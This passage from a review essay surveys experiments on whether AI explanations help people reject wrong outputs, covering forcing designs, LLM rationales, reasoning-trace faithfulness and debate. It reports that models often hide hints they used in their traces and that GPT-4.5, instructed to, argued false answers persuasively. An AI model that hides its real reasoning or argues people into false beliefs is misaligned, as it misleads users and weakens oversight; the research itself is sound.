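| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
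| Picked another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

Forcing reduced overreliance from 64 to 48 percent. But on these meals, people who had no AI still found the right ingredient almost twice as often as people in the forcing designs. Across all the meals, forcing barely changed how often people found the right ingredient (57 percent, compared with 56 percent for immediate explanations).

Those averages allow an estimate of whether forcing helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones or only made them more suspicious. Since the AI was right about three quarters of the meals, people must have picked the right ingredient on those meals about 72 percent of the time with immediate explanations and 67 percent with forcing. The gap between how often people followed right and wrong suggestions therefore grew from about 8 percentage points to about 19. This is a rough calculation from rounded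 figures, but it suggests that forcing did help people tell the two apart while also leading them to reject more correct suggestions.

The experiment cannot show that people used the explanations to do this, because nobody saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation. A user who has to wait 30 seconds or answer first may look harder at the plate, so forcing might have worked just as well without explanations.

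### Who disliked forcing, and who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average ratings differed only slightly. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system frequently averaged 3.78 with immediate explanations and 3.62 with forcing, and trust averaged 3.91 and 3.72. Neither difference was significant, although people found the forcing designs more complex. The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. People who liked and trusted a system less tended to do better when it was wrong, but they may have liked it less because they had caught its mistakes.

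The researchers also divided participants by need for cognition, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys demanding mental work. Forcing reduced overreliance from 77 to 57 percent among people high in this trait. The drop among people low in it, from 50 to 37 percent, was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups, because people high in need for cognition already did better at the task overall.

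Whether this warning holds depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly raised the share of people who found the right ingredient, from 8 to 29 percent in the high group and from 9 to 26 percent in the low group. Only the high group improved significantly at the complete task, which also required choosing the best replacement. The high group also overrelied more to begin with, so enjoying mental effort had not kept them from accepting wrong suggestions. They gave forcing significantly lower ratings for trust and preference, while the low group's ratings hardly changed.

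### Skipping an explanation as a sensible choice

The rival account is that people skip explanations when reading them isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a cost-benefit model of this kind with mazes and used it to reinterpret earlier experiments. They suggest that the review-sorting tasks used by Bansal and colleagues may have been so easy that people didn't need an explanation, while the written arguments for the law school questions may have been too hard to follow to save anyone effort.

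Online experiments may give people especially little reason to check. Buçinca and colleagues paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, with a $3 bonus only for the best performer in each of three batches of participants, so most people would have earned the same by accepting every suggestion. Zhang, Tong and colleagues also suggest, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, that long series of similar decisions may make participants complacent in a way that many real settings would not.

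People who build AI systems take shortcuts too. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) drew on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or stopping at an answer that seems good enough. They asked 119 people with machine learning experience five multiple-choice questions each about census data and a model that predicted income from it. One group had ordinary programming tools and links to further help. Two groups had ready-made charts of feature attributions, and two had interactive dashboards for exploring the model.

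| Tools | Average time (minutes) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming tools | 19.7 | 59% |
| Charts from an interpretable model | 3.9 | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 42% |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 41% |
| Google's What-if Tool | 4.6 | 42% |

People with explanation tools answered much faster and less accurately than people without them. Kaur and colleagues had expected interactive dashboards to encourage careful thought, but people who used them were just as quick as people with charts and no more accurate. They also reported more mental effort. More experience with machine learning did not predict less satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough.

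Part of the difference in accuracy may come from the questions, each of which included a wrong answer designed to appeal to someone who only glanced at the chart. One question showed the feature scores for a person and asked what income the model had predicted. Adding up the scores gave the right answer, but someone who noticed only a single large negative score would be tempted by the wrong one. The group with ordinary tools saw that chart only if they asked for a hint, so they were less likely to be misled by it. They could also produce explanations with code, so the experiment mainly compares being given charts with having to request or create them.

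The experiment also tested whether people understood a model, not whether they could spot its wrong outputs. Still, the short times suggest that people did not study the explanations carefully. Everyone received a $25 gift card for finishing, whatever their score, so they had no financial reason to look beyond a plausible answer. Kaur and colleagues emphasise that satisficing can work well or badly, depending on the shortcut. In their experiment, it saved people about 15 minutes and lowered their accuracy by about 17 percentage points. A practitioner deciding whether to release a credit model would have much more reason to take the time.

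### Findings that separate the two accounts

Much of this evidence fits both accounts. A person who skims a chart may be acting on habit or may have judged that reading it isn't worth the effort. The maze experiments are more informative because they varied the effort and reward of checking. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the path was easier to follow and when a correct answer earned them more, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

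People accepted no more wrong suggestions with the written directions, which were tedious to check, than with no explanation. They should have accepted more if they took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, so the result suggests that they ignored the directions. Together with the Eurovision result, this counts against the strongest version of the dual-process account, in which any explanation raises reliance.

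The success of forcing seems to favour the dual-process account, because the forcing designs changed neither the explanation nor the reward. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing may have worked by making the task harder, which made engaging with the explanation more worthwhile. The difficulty ratings in Buçinca and colleagues' study give this little support, since people found the task about equally difficult with immediate explanations (2.86 out of 5) and with forcing (2.84). A simpler cost-benefit account is that someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway loses no time by studying the plate. To separate these possibilities, an experiment would need to vary both forcing and payment, with and without explanations.

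The two accounts are also compatible. A loan officer might start by reading every explanation, find that it rarely changes the decision, and sensibly stop. After a few months, skipping explanations would be a habit, and the officer might do it even when a loan is large enough to justify a careful check.

### When more is at stake

If people skip checks because little is at stake, raising the stakes should help, as the larger bonus did in the mazes. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found a different result in a task with no easy way to check.

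In the experiment, 52 people diagnosed a made-up bone disease in virtual creatures built from eight blocks. They looked at 40 images alone, then at the same images with advice from an AI that was right about 28 of them. They weren't aware that the images were repeated. The AI gave no explanations. For 24 people, the disease was mild and the possible bonus was £1.50. For the other 28, it was life-threatening, the possible bonus was £4.50, and they had to be more accurate to keep it. Copying the AI every time would have earned this group no bonus.

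People in the raised-stakes group took the task seriously enough to spend longer on each diagnosis when they had the AI's help, but the extra time did not help them find its errors. They overrelied on the AI more than the low-stakes group did. When their first answer was right and the AI contradicted it, they typically kept their answer 33 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent in the low-stakes group (p = 0.054).

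In Johnson's low-stakes group, people who took longer over a decision were more likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice. The odds roughly tripled with each standard deviation of extra time. In the raised-stakes group, the estimates imply almost no relationship (3.09 × 0.32 is about 1), although Johnson describes these participants as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took. People tend to take longer over harder cases, so the figures do not show what would happen if the same person spent more time on the same image.

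The study was small, and both groups typically rated the task's importance 5 out of 5, so the difference in stakes may not have felt large. But its contrast with the mazes makes sense, because higher stakes can give people a reason to check an output without giving them a way to check it. Someone who is paid more to follow a highlighted path can check whether it crosses a wall, but someone who is paid more to diagnose an ambiguous image may only become more anxious about disagreeing with the AI.

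Neither experiment tested deadlines, which in a hospital may matter as much as stakes. The FDA's view that automation bias gets worse under time pressure fits both accounts, since a deadline makes quick thinking more likely and leaves less time to spare for reading. The 30-second wait in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment did the opposite, giving people time they could not use for anything else. Kaur and colleagues deliberately left out urgent work such as medicine and aviation, where people may have to think hard in very little time, because machine learning practitioners rarely face such urgency.

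## Whether explanations written by language models inform or persuade

Reading an explanation carefully helps people only if right and wrong answers come with noticeably different explanations. The fifth premise is that readers become more willing to accept right outputs and less willing to accept wrong ones. This premise is less likely to hold for language models' explanations than for feature attributions, because almost anyone can read what the models write. A loan officer who can't interpret a SHAP chart usually knows that she can't. But when a model writes that repayment is doubtful because the applicant's income is irregular, she understands every word and may not notice that she can't judge whether irregular income matters in this case.

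A language model can also write a rationale for almost any answer. In several of the experiments below, researchers got explanations of wrong answers by asking a model why the wrong answer was correct. If every answer comes with a plausible rationale, having one doesn't change the odds that the answer is right. A rationale can then help readers judge the answer only if they can find something in it that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

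### Answers that people could look up

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answer came alone or with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both. Participants could open the links but not search the web, and nobody told them whether their answers were right.

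| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points, but the difference between these increases could well be due to chance. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002). When an explanation accompanied the sources, acceptance was higher than with sources alone, by 6.5 points for right answers and 8.7 points for wrong ones.

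Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations without sources averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made people less likely to have a follow-up question. When a wrong answer came alone, 65 percent wrote a question they would have liked to ask, compared with 28 percent when it came with an explanation.

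The benefit of sources is hard to interpret. Participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never did. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful. The sources were also unusually good. The researchers took them from the search engine Perplexity and found them real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they tended to contradict the wrong answers. Sources that repeated the AI's mistakes would instead make people less likely to answer correctly.

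Three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one for the wrong answer about Brazil put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half, not two thirds. People still accepted the wrong answer 69.7 percent of the time when they saw one of these three explanations, compared with 83.3 percent for the nine consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not introduce the contradictions deliberately, so other features of those three questions may account for some of the difference.

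### Problems that people can follow but not solve

Anyone can look up the population of Brazil. Palod and colleagues studied people who could not check an answer independently but knew enough to follow an argument for it. They recruited high school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. One problem asks for the value of this integral:

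∫ x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) dx, from −π/2 to π/2

Few people would think of the trick that solves it, which is to replace x with −x and add the result to the original. The two fractions 1/(1 + eˣ) and eˣ/(1 + eˣ) then sum to 1, which removes the exponential. Someone who remembers some calculus can follow this step and the rest of the solution, which gives π²/4 − 2.

Each participant judged whether eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Four of the answers were correct. Participants were split into five groups of 25. The first group saw only the answers, the second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace by a different model. For the fourth group, another model wrote a rationale arguing that the answer was correct, and for the fifth, it wrote a two-sided explanation with reasons for and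 against the answer.

Palod and colleagues report the share of right answers each group accepted and the share of its judgments that were correct. Because half the answers were right, the share of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from these two figures. For example, people shown the full trace accepted 76.0 percent of right answers and judged 60.4 percent of all answers correctly. They must therefore have rejected 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8 percent of the wrong answers and accepted 55.2 percent.

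| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 | 53.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 | 56.2% |
| One-sided rationale | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 | 60.4% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

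Traces and one-sided rationales helped people tell right answers from wrong ones in the study by Palod and colleagues, who nonetheless conclude that both are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided explanation really helped. If the trace had only persuaded people, acceptance of right and wrong answers should have risen by similar amounts, but it rose by 15.1 points for right answers and 1.9 points for wrong ones. With the trace, people accepted right answers 20.8 points more often than wrong ones, the same gap as with the two-sided explanation. Discrimination, measured by d′, was 0.19 with the answer alone, 0.46 with the one-sided rationale, 0.54 with the two-sided explanation and 0.58 with the trace.

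Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and state that traces and rationales increased it. But in their table, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer (47.3 percent), and lower when they saw it with a rationale (43.9 percent) or a trace (41.9 percent). The group that saw only the answers also did worst, scoring little better than a coin toss.

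The two-sided explanation made people more cautious about wrong answers than the other explanations did. Whether that makes it better than the trace depends on how often the AI is right. If people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, and the AI were right 90 percent of the time, they would judge 72.9 percent of answers correctly with the trace and 66.2 percent with the two-sided explanation. Someone who accepted every answer from that AI would do better than both groups, at 90 percent. If the AI were right only 20 percent of the time, people would judge 51.0 percent correctly with the trace and 56.0 percent with the two-sided explanation.

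It is unclear how the two-sided explanation produced this caution. The only published example is about the integral, which R1 had solved correctly. Its case against the answer lists mistakes that somebody might make, such as forgetting to divide by two, but doesn't identify any that R1 made, so similar objections could be raised against almost any answer.

The experiment was too small to settle any of this. Each group made about 200 judgments, so the 6.6-point gain in accuracy from the trace or the two-sided explanation has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The true margin is probably wider, because each person contributed eight judgments. Acceptance of right answers rose with the trace by slightly more than its margin of error of about 13 points. The results are therefore consistent with either a useful gain in people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones or no gain, and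 they are weak evidence that traces persuade without informing.

Participants' sense of being helped was unreliable. They agreed that the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer for 83.0 percent of one-sided rationales and only 56.5 percent of traces, even though a different model had written the rationales afterwards, without being asked how R1 had worked. Participants accepted the answer in 86.7 percent of cases where they found the trace helpful and 35.6 percent of cases where they did not. Palod and colleagues' figures imply that the answer was right in about 55 percent of the first set of cases and 44 percent of the second, so finding a trace helpful was a much weaker sign of correctness than participants took it to be.

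A more favourable result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT law school test.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability that the answer is right | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
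| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People did much better with the language model's explanations, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, as the fifth premise requires. The figures imply that the AI was right on 60 percent of the questions, so these participants also outperformed it. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can test each step of an explanation against the text. This cannot fully explain the improvement, though, because Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from short written arguments on LSAT questions. The study was also small, with between 80 and 90 participants, judging by its test statistics.

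### Predictions that no argument can settle

For many decisions, a reader can understand the rationale and still not know whether the answer is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone had a high income. Participants saw a short profile and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70 percent of the time. Some got no explanation. For the others, GPT-4o wrote one in a plain, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, which appeared word by word to encourage people to read it. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

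The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive style did not clearly increase reliance, perhaps because its exaggerated language put readers off. Only the neutral style did in this experiment, so a developer can't prevent persuasion just by asking the model for neutral prose.

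A user who doubts an explanation can question the model about it, which might expose a false argument. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In the first, 123 students answered two-option questions about science, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer, whether it was true or false. The fifth question was always one the student had felt unsure about, and the model always argued against the student's first answer.

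The model persuaded the student 79 percent of the time on this last question. It succeeded 82 percent of the time when arguing for the false answer and 76 percent when arguing for the true one, a difference that could be due to chance. The students' average confidence rose from 21 to 76 percent, while their accuracy went from 51 to 47 percent.

Across the experiments, people learned to discount a consistently inaccurate model only if they saw the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, the inaccurate model persuaded them 21 percent of the time and a consistently accurate one 67 percent. Without it, the inaccurate model persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the accurate one 38 percent. True arguments had an advantage over false ones only when people were already very confident in their position, which fits the view that users need some knowledge of their own to recognise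 a bad argument.

These conditions are hard for the user. The researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong and told the model to persuade by any means, including false information. Most mistakes in ordinary use come from models without such instructions. Conversations in the first experiment also lasted little more than a minute on average, so users had less time to check the model's claims than they would with a written derivation. But the experiments show that a model can be nearly as persuasive when it argues for a false answer as when it argues for a true one.

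### Which flaws readers notice

A rationale for a wrong answer may contain a contradiction or an invented fact, or skip a step that would have failed. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these flaws people notice. Each of 800 participants saw a picture, a description of a social situation, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers started with sound chains of reasoning and introduced one kind of flaw into most of them.

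| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error | Average agreement with the verdict (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

People noticed most contradictions and invented details but failed to notice about 60 percent of the missing steps. In unaltered reasoning from six AI models, missing steps were the most common flaw, appearing in roughly 56 to 68 percent of the chains of reasoning. Not every missing step is a real failure, since a reader may easily fill in an obvious one. The same six models were also worse at detecting missing steps than the other flaws, so having a second AI check the reasoning would not remove the problem.

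People also reported errors more often when the reasoning used cautious words such as "might" (50.4 percent of the time) than when it used confident ones such as "definitely" (40.5 percent). These averages appear to include sound chains of reasoning, where any reported error is a false alarm. Confident wording may therefore have made people less ready to report errors of any kind, although the drop was largest for missing steps. The wording did not measurably change how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the AI.

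Moral questions also lack an agreed answer, so this experiment measures whether people notice bad reasoning, not whether they reject wrong outputs. A person can do one without the other. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who noticed the flaw agreed less with the verdict (3.30) than those who missed it (4.08), but disliking a verdict may also lead someone to look for flaws. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) proposes a more exact test, in which people report that something is wrong and also locate the faulty step. Researchers could then use the test to compare ways of laying out the same reasoning.

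### Evidence next to the explanation

Kim and colleagues' participants had to leave the page to consult a source, and most did not. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the evidence one click away in the same window. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the same experiment, so the two papers do not count as separate support. The 208 participants judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it takes to build. Each claim came with two documents, and participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

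| Explanation shown | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the verdict and its certainty | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

All three groups used correct verdicts far more often than incorrect ones, and the explanations made no significant difference to this. All but three people opened at least one document, and access to the evidence seems to have removed both the danger of the explanations and most of their value.

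The explanations led people to open less of the evidence. That may be a sensible way to save time if the explanation summarises the documents well, but they could accept a wrong verdict if the explanation leaves out the passage that refutes it.

The experiment made checking easier than it is in ordinary use. Participants were given two relevant documents for each claim, which the instructions described as reasonably reliable. They had up to five minutes per claim and lost nothing by asking for more research. In an early trial without a time limit, people focused so much on the documents that they neglected the AI's verdict and explanation, so the researchers changed the task to draw attention back to the AI's output. People who are able and willing to read the evidence may not need the explanation.

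### A faithful explanation that misleads

An experiment on energy forecasting suggests why making explanations faithful may not be enough to solve the problem. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), a conventional forecasting model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use, and two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, turned its SHAP scores into prose. The same two language models, not people, judged the explanations, so the results can only suggest how human readers might respond.

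In one of five tasks, the researchers falsified the household's recent consumption, making it look low in winter and high in summer, and asked the judges which forecasts were unreliable. The judges already had the input data, the SHAP scores and the forecasting model's record of accuracy. They identified 30 percent of the unreliable forecasts without the prose explanation and 15 percent with it. With the explanation, they also accepted slightly more of the reliable forecasts, 98.3 percent instead of 95.0 percent. The difference between their acceptance rates for reliable and unreliable forecasts therefore shrank from 25 percentage points to about 13.

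The explanations correctly described how the forecasting model had used the figures, but the figures were faulty, and an orderly account of how they led to the forecast seems to have made them look normal. In the other four tasks, the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. An explanation for a different week raised the judges' confidence about as much as the right one, much as placebic explanations can raise people's trust.

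### When faithfulness matters

Language models' explanations are often not faithful, meaning they don't accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Readers can judge plausibility themselves, but establishing faithfulness takes experiments on the model, such as checking whether the explanation changes when researchers scramble the model's internal settings.

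A common test for reasoning traces is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B because of the hint, a faithful trace should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they used less than 20 percent of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a newer evaluation of 12 models with downloadable weights, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. It also reports that training models only to reach correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. The rates depend on the model, the task and the test, but none of these results justifies treating a trace as a reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

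Fok and Weld think it matters little for a single decision whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its answer, as long as it lets the user verify that answer. They consider a faithful explanation useless if it doesn't, and give the example of a large linear model, which adds up weighted inputs. A list of all its weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to check a decision. Kim and colleagues similarly define an explanation as support for an answer, whether or not it describes how the model got there.

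Fok and Weld are right about the integral. Any argument for a wrong value must contain a false statement, an invalid step or a gap, even if the model took the value from a hint and wrote the argument afterwards. A reader who can check every step therefore does not need to know where the answer came from.

In a loan decision, by contrast, true and relevant statements can support a wrong prediction. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan mainly because of the applicant's postcode, but its explanation cites two missed payments and an irregular income. The loan officer confirms both facts in the bank's records, finds the reasoning sensible and accepts the recommendation. A faithful explanation would have mentioned the postcode, and she could have objected to it. She needs the explanation to be faithful because she cannot verify that the applicant will default and has to judge the prediction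 by its reasons.

The less a user can verify an answer, the more it matters whether the explanation is faithful. This makes Fok and Weld's point least helpful to the people the assumption is meant to serve. An unfaithful explanation may still give them some information. If traces for wrong answers more often contain confused or contradictory passages, a reader can treat such passages as a warning without knowing what produced the answer. This could be how traces helped Palod and colleagues' participants, if they helped at all. But Palod and colleagues cite research that found only a loose connection between a trace's correctness and its answer's correctness.

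Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do. A loan officer who reads many unfaithful rationales about missed payments may conclude that the model is good at judging payment histories, when it has been sorting applicants by postcode. A refused borrower needs a faithful explanation even more, because disputing the missed payments would achieve nothing if the refusal was based on postcode.

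An explanation can be accurate in everything it states and still leave out what matters most. *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which a model lacks if its reasoning omits key factors, even if it otherwise appears faithful. An unmentioned hint or postcode is one such omission. These omissions are hard for readers to notice, since most readers in Park and colleagues' experiment missed even the missing steps that left a gap in the visible reasoning.

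## Showing arguments for and against an answer

Readers easily miss what a one-sided explanation leaves out. One proposed remedy is to show them arguments for each answer. Someone who knows the material and argues for the other answer could then point out a missing step or an omitted fact. The loan officer would read that the applicant missed two payments, but also that he has kept the same job for eight years.

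Showing arguments for and against an answer looks most promising when the answer gives the doctor no particular spot to check, as when the CT tool reports no bleed. An adviser assigned to argue that there is a bleed would have to name a place, and the doctor could look there. If she saw fresh blood, she would have caught a bleed the tool missed. If the adviser could point only to a calcium deposit, the doctor would have some reason to believe the tool, provided the adviser would have found a real bleed.

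### Consultancy and debate

In experiments on this idea, a person called the judge chooses between two answers. In consultancy, one adviser argues for one of the answers. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and can usually reply to each other. The advisers may be people or AI systems. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise and train AI systems that know more than their judges. The method assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

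Consultancy resembles an ordinary AI explanation because the user sees a case for one answer from a source that may be wrong. But in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and several later experiments, the consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer, so a judge who always agreed would score 50 percent. An AI product normally recommends the answer it rates as most likely, which researchers call open consultancy, so a user who always agrees is right as often as the AI. Debate can therefore beat consultancy in an experiment and still give worse results than accepting everything a good AI recommends.

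### Judges who could not read the text

The first human experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave participants questions about a long text they had not read. For each question, participants saw one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, both written by people who knew the text. The arguments did not help participants choose the right answer. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that adding a round of counter-arguments made no difference.

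A later project by Michael and colleagues had better results, as did *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Both used questions about science-fiction stories that only the advisers could read. The advisers could quote short passages, and the software marked the quotations that matched the story word for word, so the judges knew which were genuine.

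| Who argued | Judges right after debate | Judges right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People, many of them competitive debaters (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

Judges in human debates had seen only about 3.5 percent of the story when they decided. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies, so having a second adviser did not give judges more to read. Consultancy still helped Khan and colleagues' judges, who scored 60 percent with no help and 78 percent with a consultant, even though the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. One-sided arguments can inform people who can rely on the quotations in them.

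Consultancy is more dangerous when the adviser is good at lying. Skilled people who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges, who chose correctly 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74 percent when it argued for the right one. This helps explain why debate had no advantage in the GPT-4 experiment. Khan and colleagues varied persuasiveness directly, with language models as judges, and found that more persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. If people respond in the same way, opposing arguments will matter more as AI systems become more convincing.

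Michael and colleagues also read the human sessions in which the judge chose the wrong answer. In 52 percent of the mistakes after consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A debate opponent can supply that evidence without being asked. But in 46 percent of the mistakes after debate, the honest debater had not used important evidence, and in 38 percent the judge had overlooked a clear argument the honest debater had made.

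None of these scores shows that a user should hold a debate instead of accepting an AI's answer. In Khan and colleagues' tests, a language model that could read the stories answered 92.5 percent of similar questions correctly, more than the human judges did after a debate. Debate is meant for cases where the judge has no good reason to trust the AI that knows the answer.

### Judges who lacked knowledge of the subject

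People who have not read a story lack specific facts that quotations can supply. The participants in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead knew little about a whole subject. The paper's five experiments, with 507 participants in total, covered ten scientific and technical developments, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Claude Opus 4.5 played every debater and consultant, and it had no hidden text to quote from.

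Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had funded research into such flights and lost interest because they were not viable.

After debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028). After consultancy, it fell from 51.25 to 48.75 percent, which could easily be due to chance. Readers can work out the numbers behind these results from the percentages of people who changed their answers.

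| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 | 41 |
| Right after | 53 | 39 |
| Wrong before, right after | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right before, wrong after | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The debate group's starting score was ten points lower than the consultancy group's and below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the debate group had more mistakes to correct. One likely reason for the gap is that 51 percent of the debate group held the correct general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, compared with 60 percent of the consultancy group.

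The last two rows of the table allow for this difference. People corrected their mistakes about as often after consultancy as after debate. But nearly half of those who had been right gave up the correct answer after consultancy, compared with about one in ten after debate. As the fifth premise requires, debate mostly changed the minds of people who were wrong, while consultancy changed people's minds whether they were right or wrong.

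The final score of 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing, because with 92 people it has a margin of error of about 10 points. It is 8.9 points above the consultancy group's final score, but that gap has a margin of error of about 15 points. The debate group also earned more, an average of £16.93 an hour compared with £11.48 for the consultancy group, which may have affected how much effort people made.

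Other data from Carro and colleagues give a firmer estimate. Two more groups, of 127 and 105 people, read debates and answered again before discussing them with anyone else. Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent in the first group and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent in the second, but neither rise was significant on its own. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent. The combined result is clearly above chance and the starting accuracy was close to 50 percent, so debate probably does help, but by about 10 points rather than 16.

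Debate helped the people who most needed it, but not enough. In the main debate group, the accuracy of participants who held a false general belief rose from 20.0 to 44.4 percent, which is still worse than random guessing. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. After debate, average confidence rose from 58 to 68.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned. After a debate about the 1970s ban, for instance, the researchers might ask whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. The 89 people in this experiment were right 58.4 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

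By comparison, Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, chose the true statement about 85 percent of the time before reading any debate. People who only wanted the right answer would have done much better by asking a model directly.

### Judges who know what the AI thinks

The participants in these debates did not know which answer the AI itself would have given. Users of an AI product usually do, and knowing it may affect how they read everything else. Psychologists call the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief confirmation bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies, reported in *Confirmation bias*, in which people could see or ask for the AI's own answer. The AI was right on 75 percent of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

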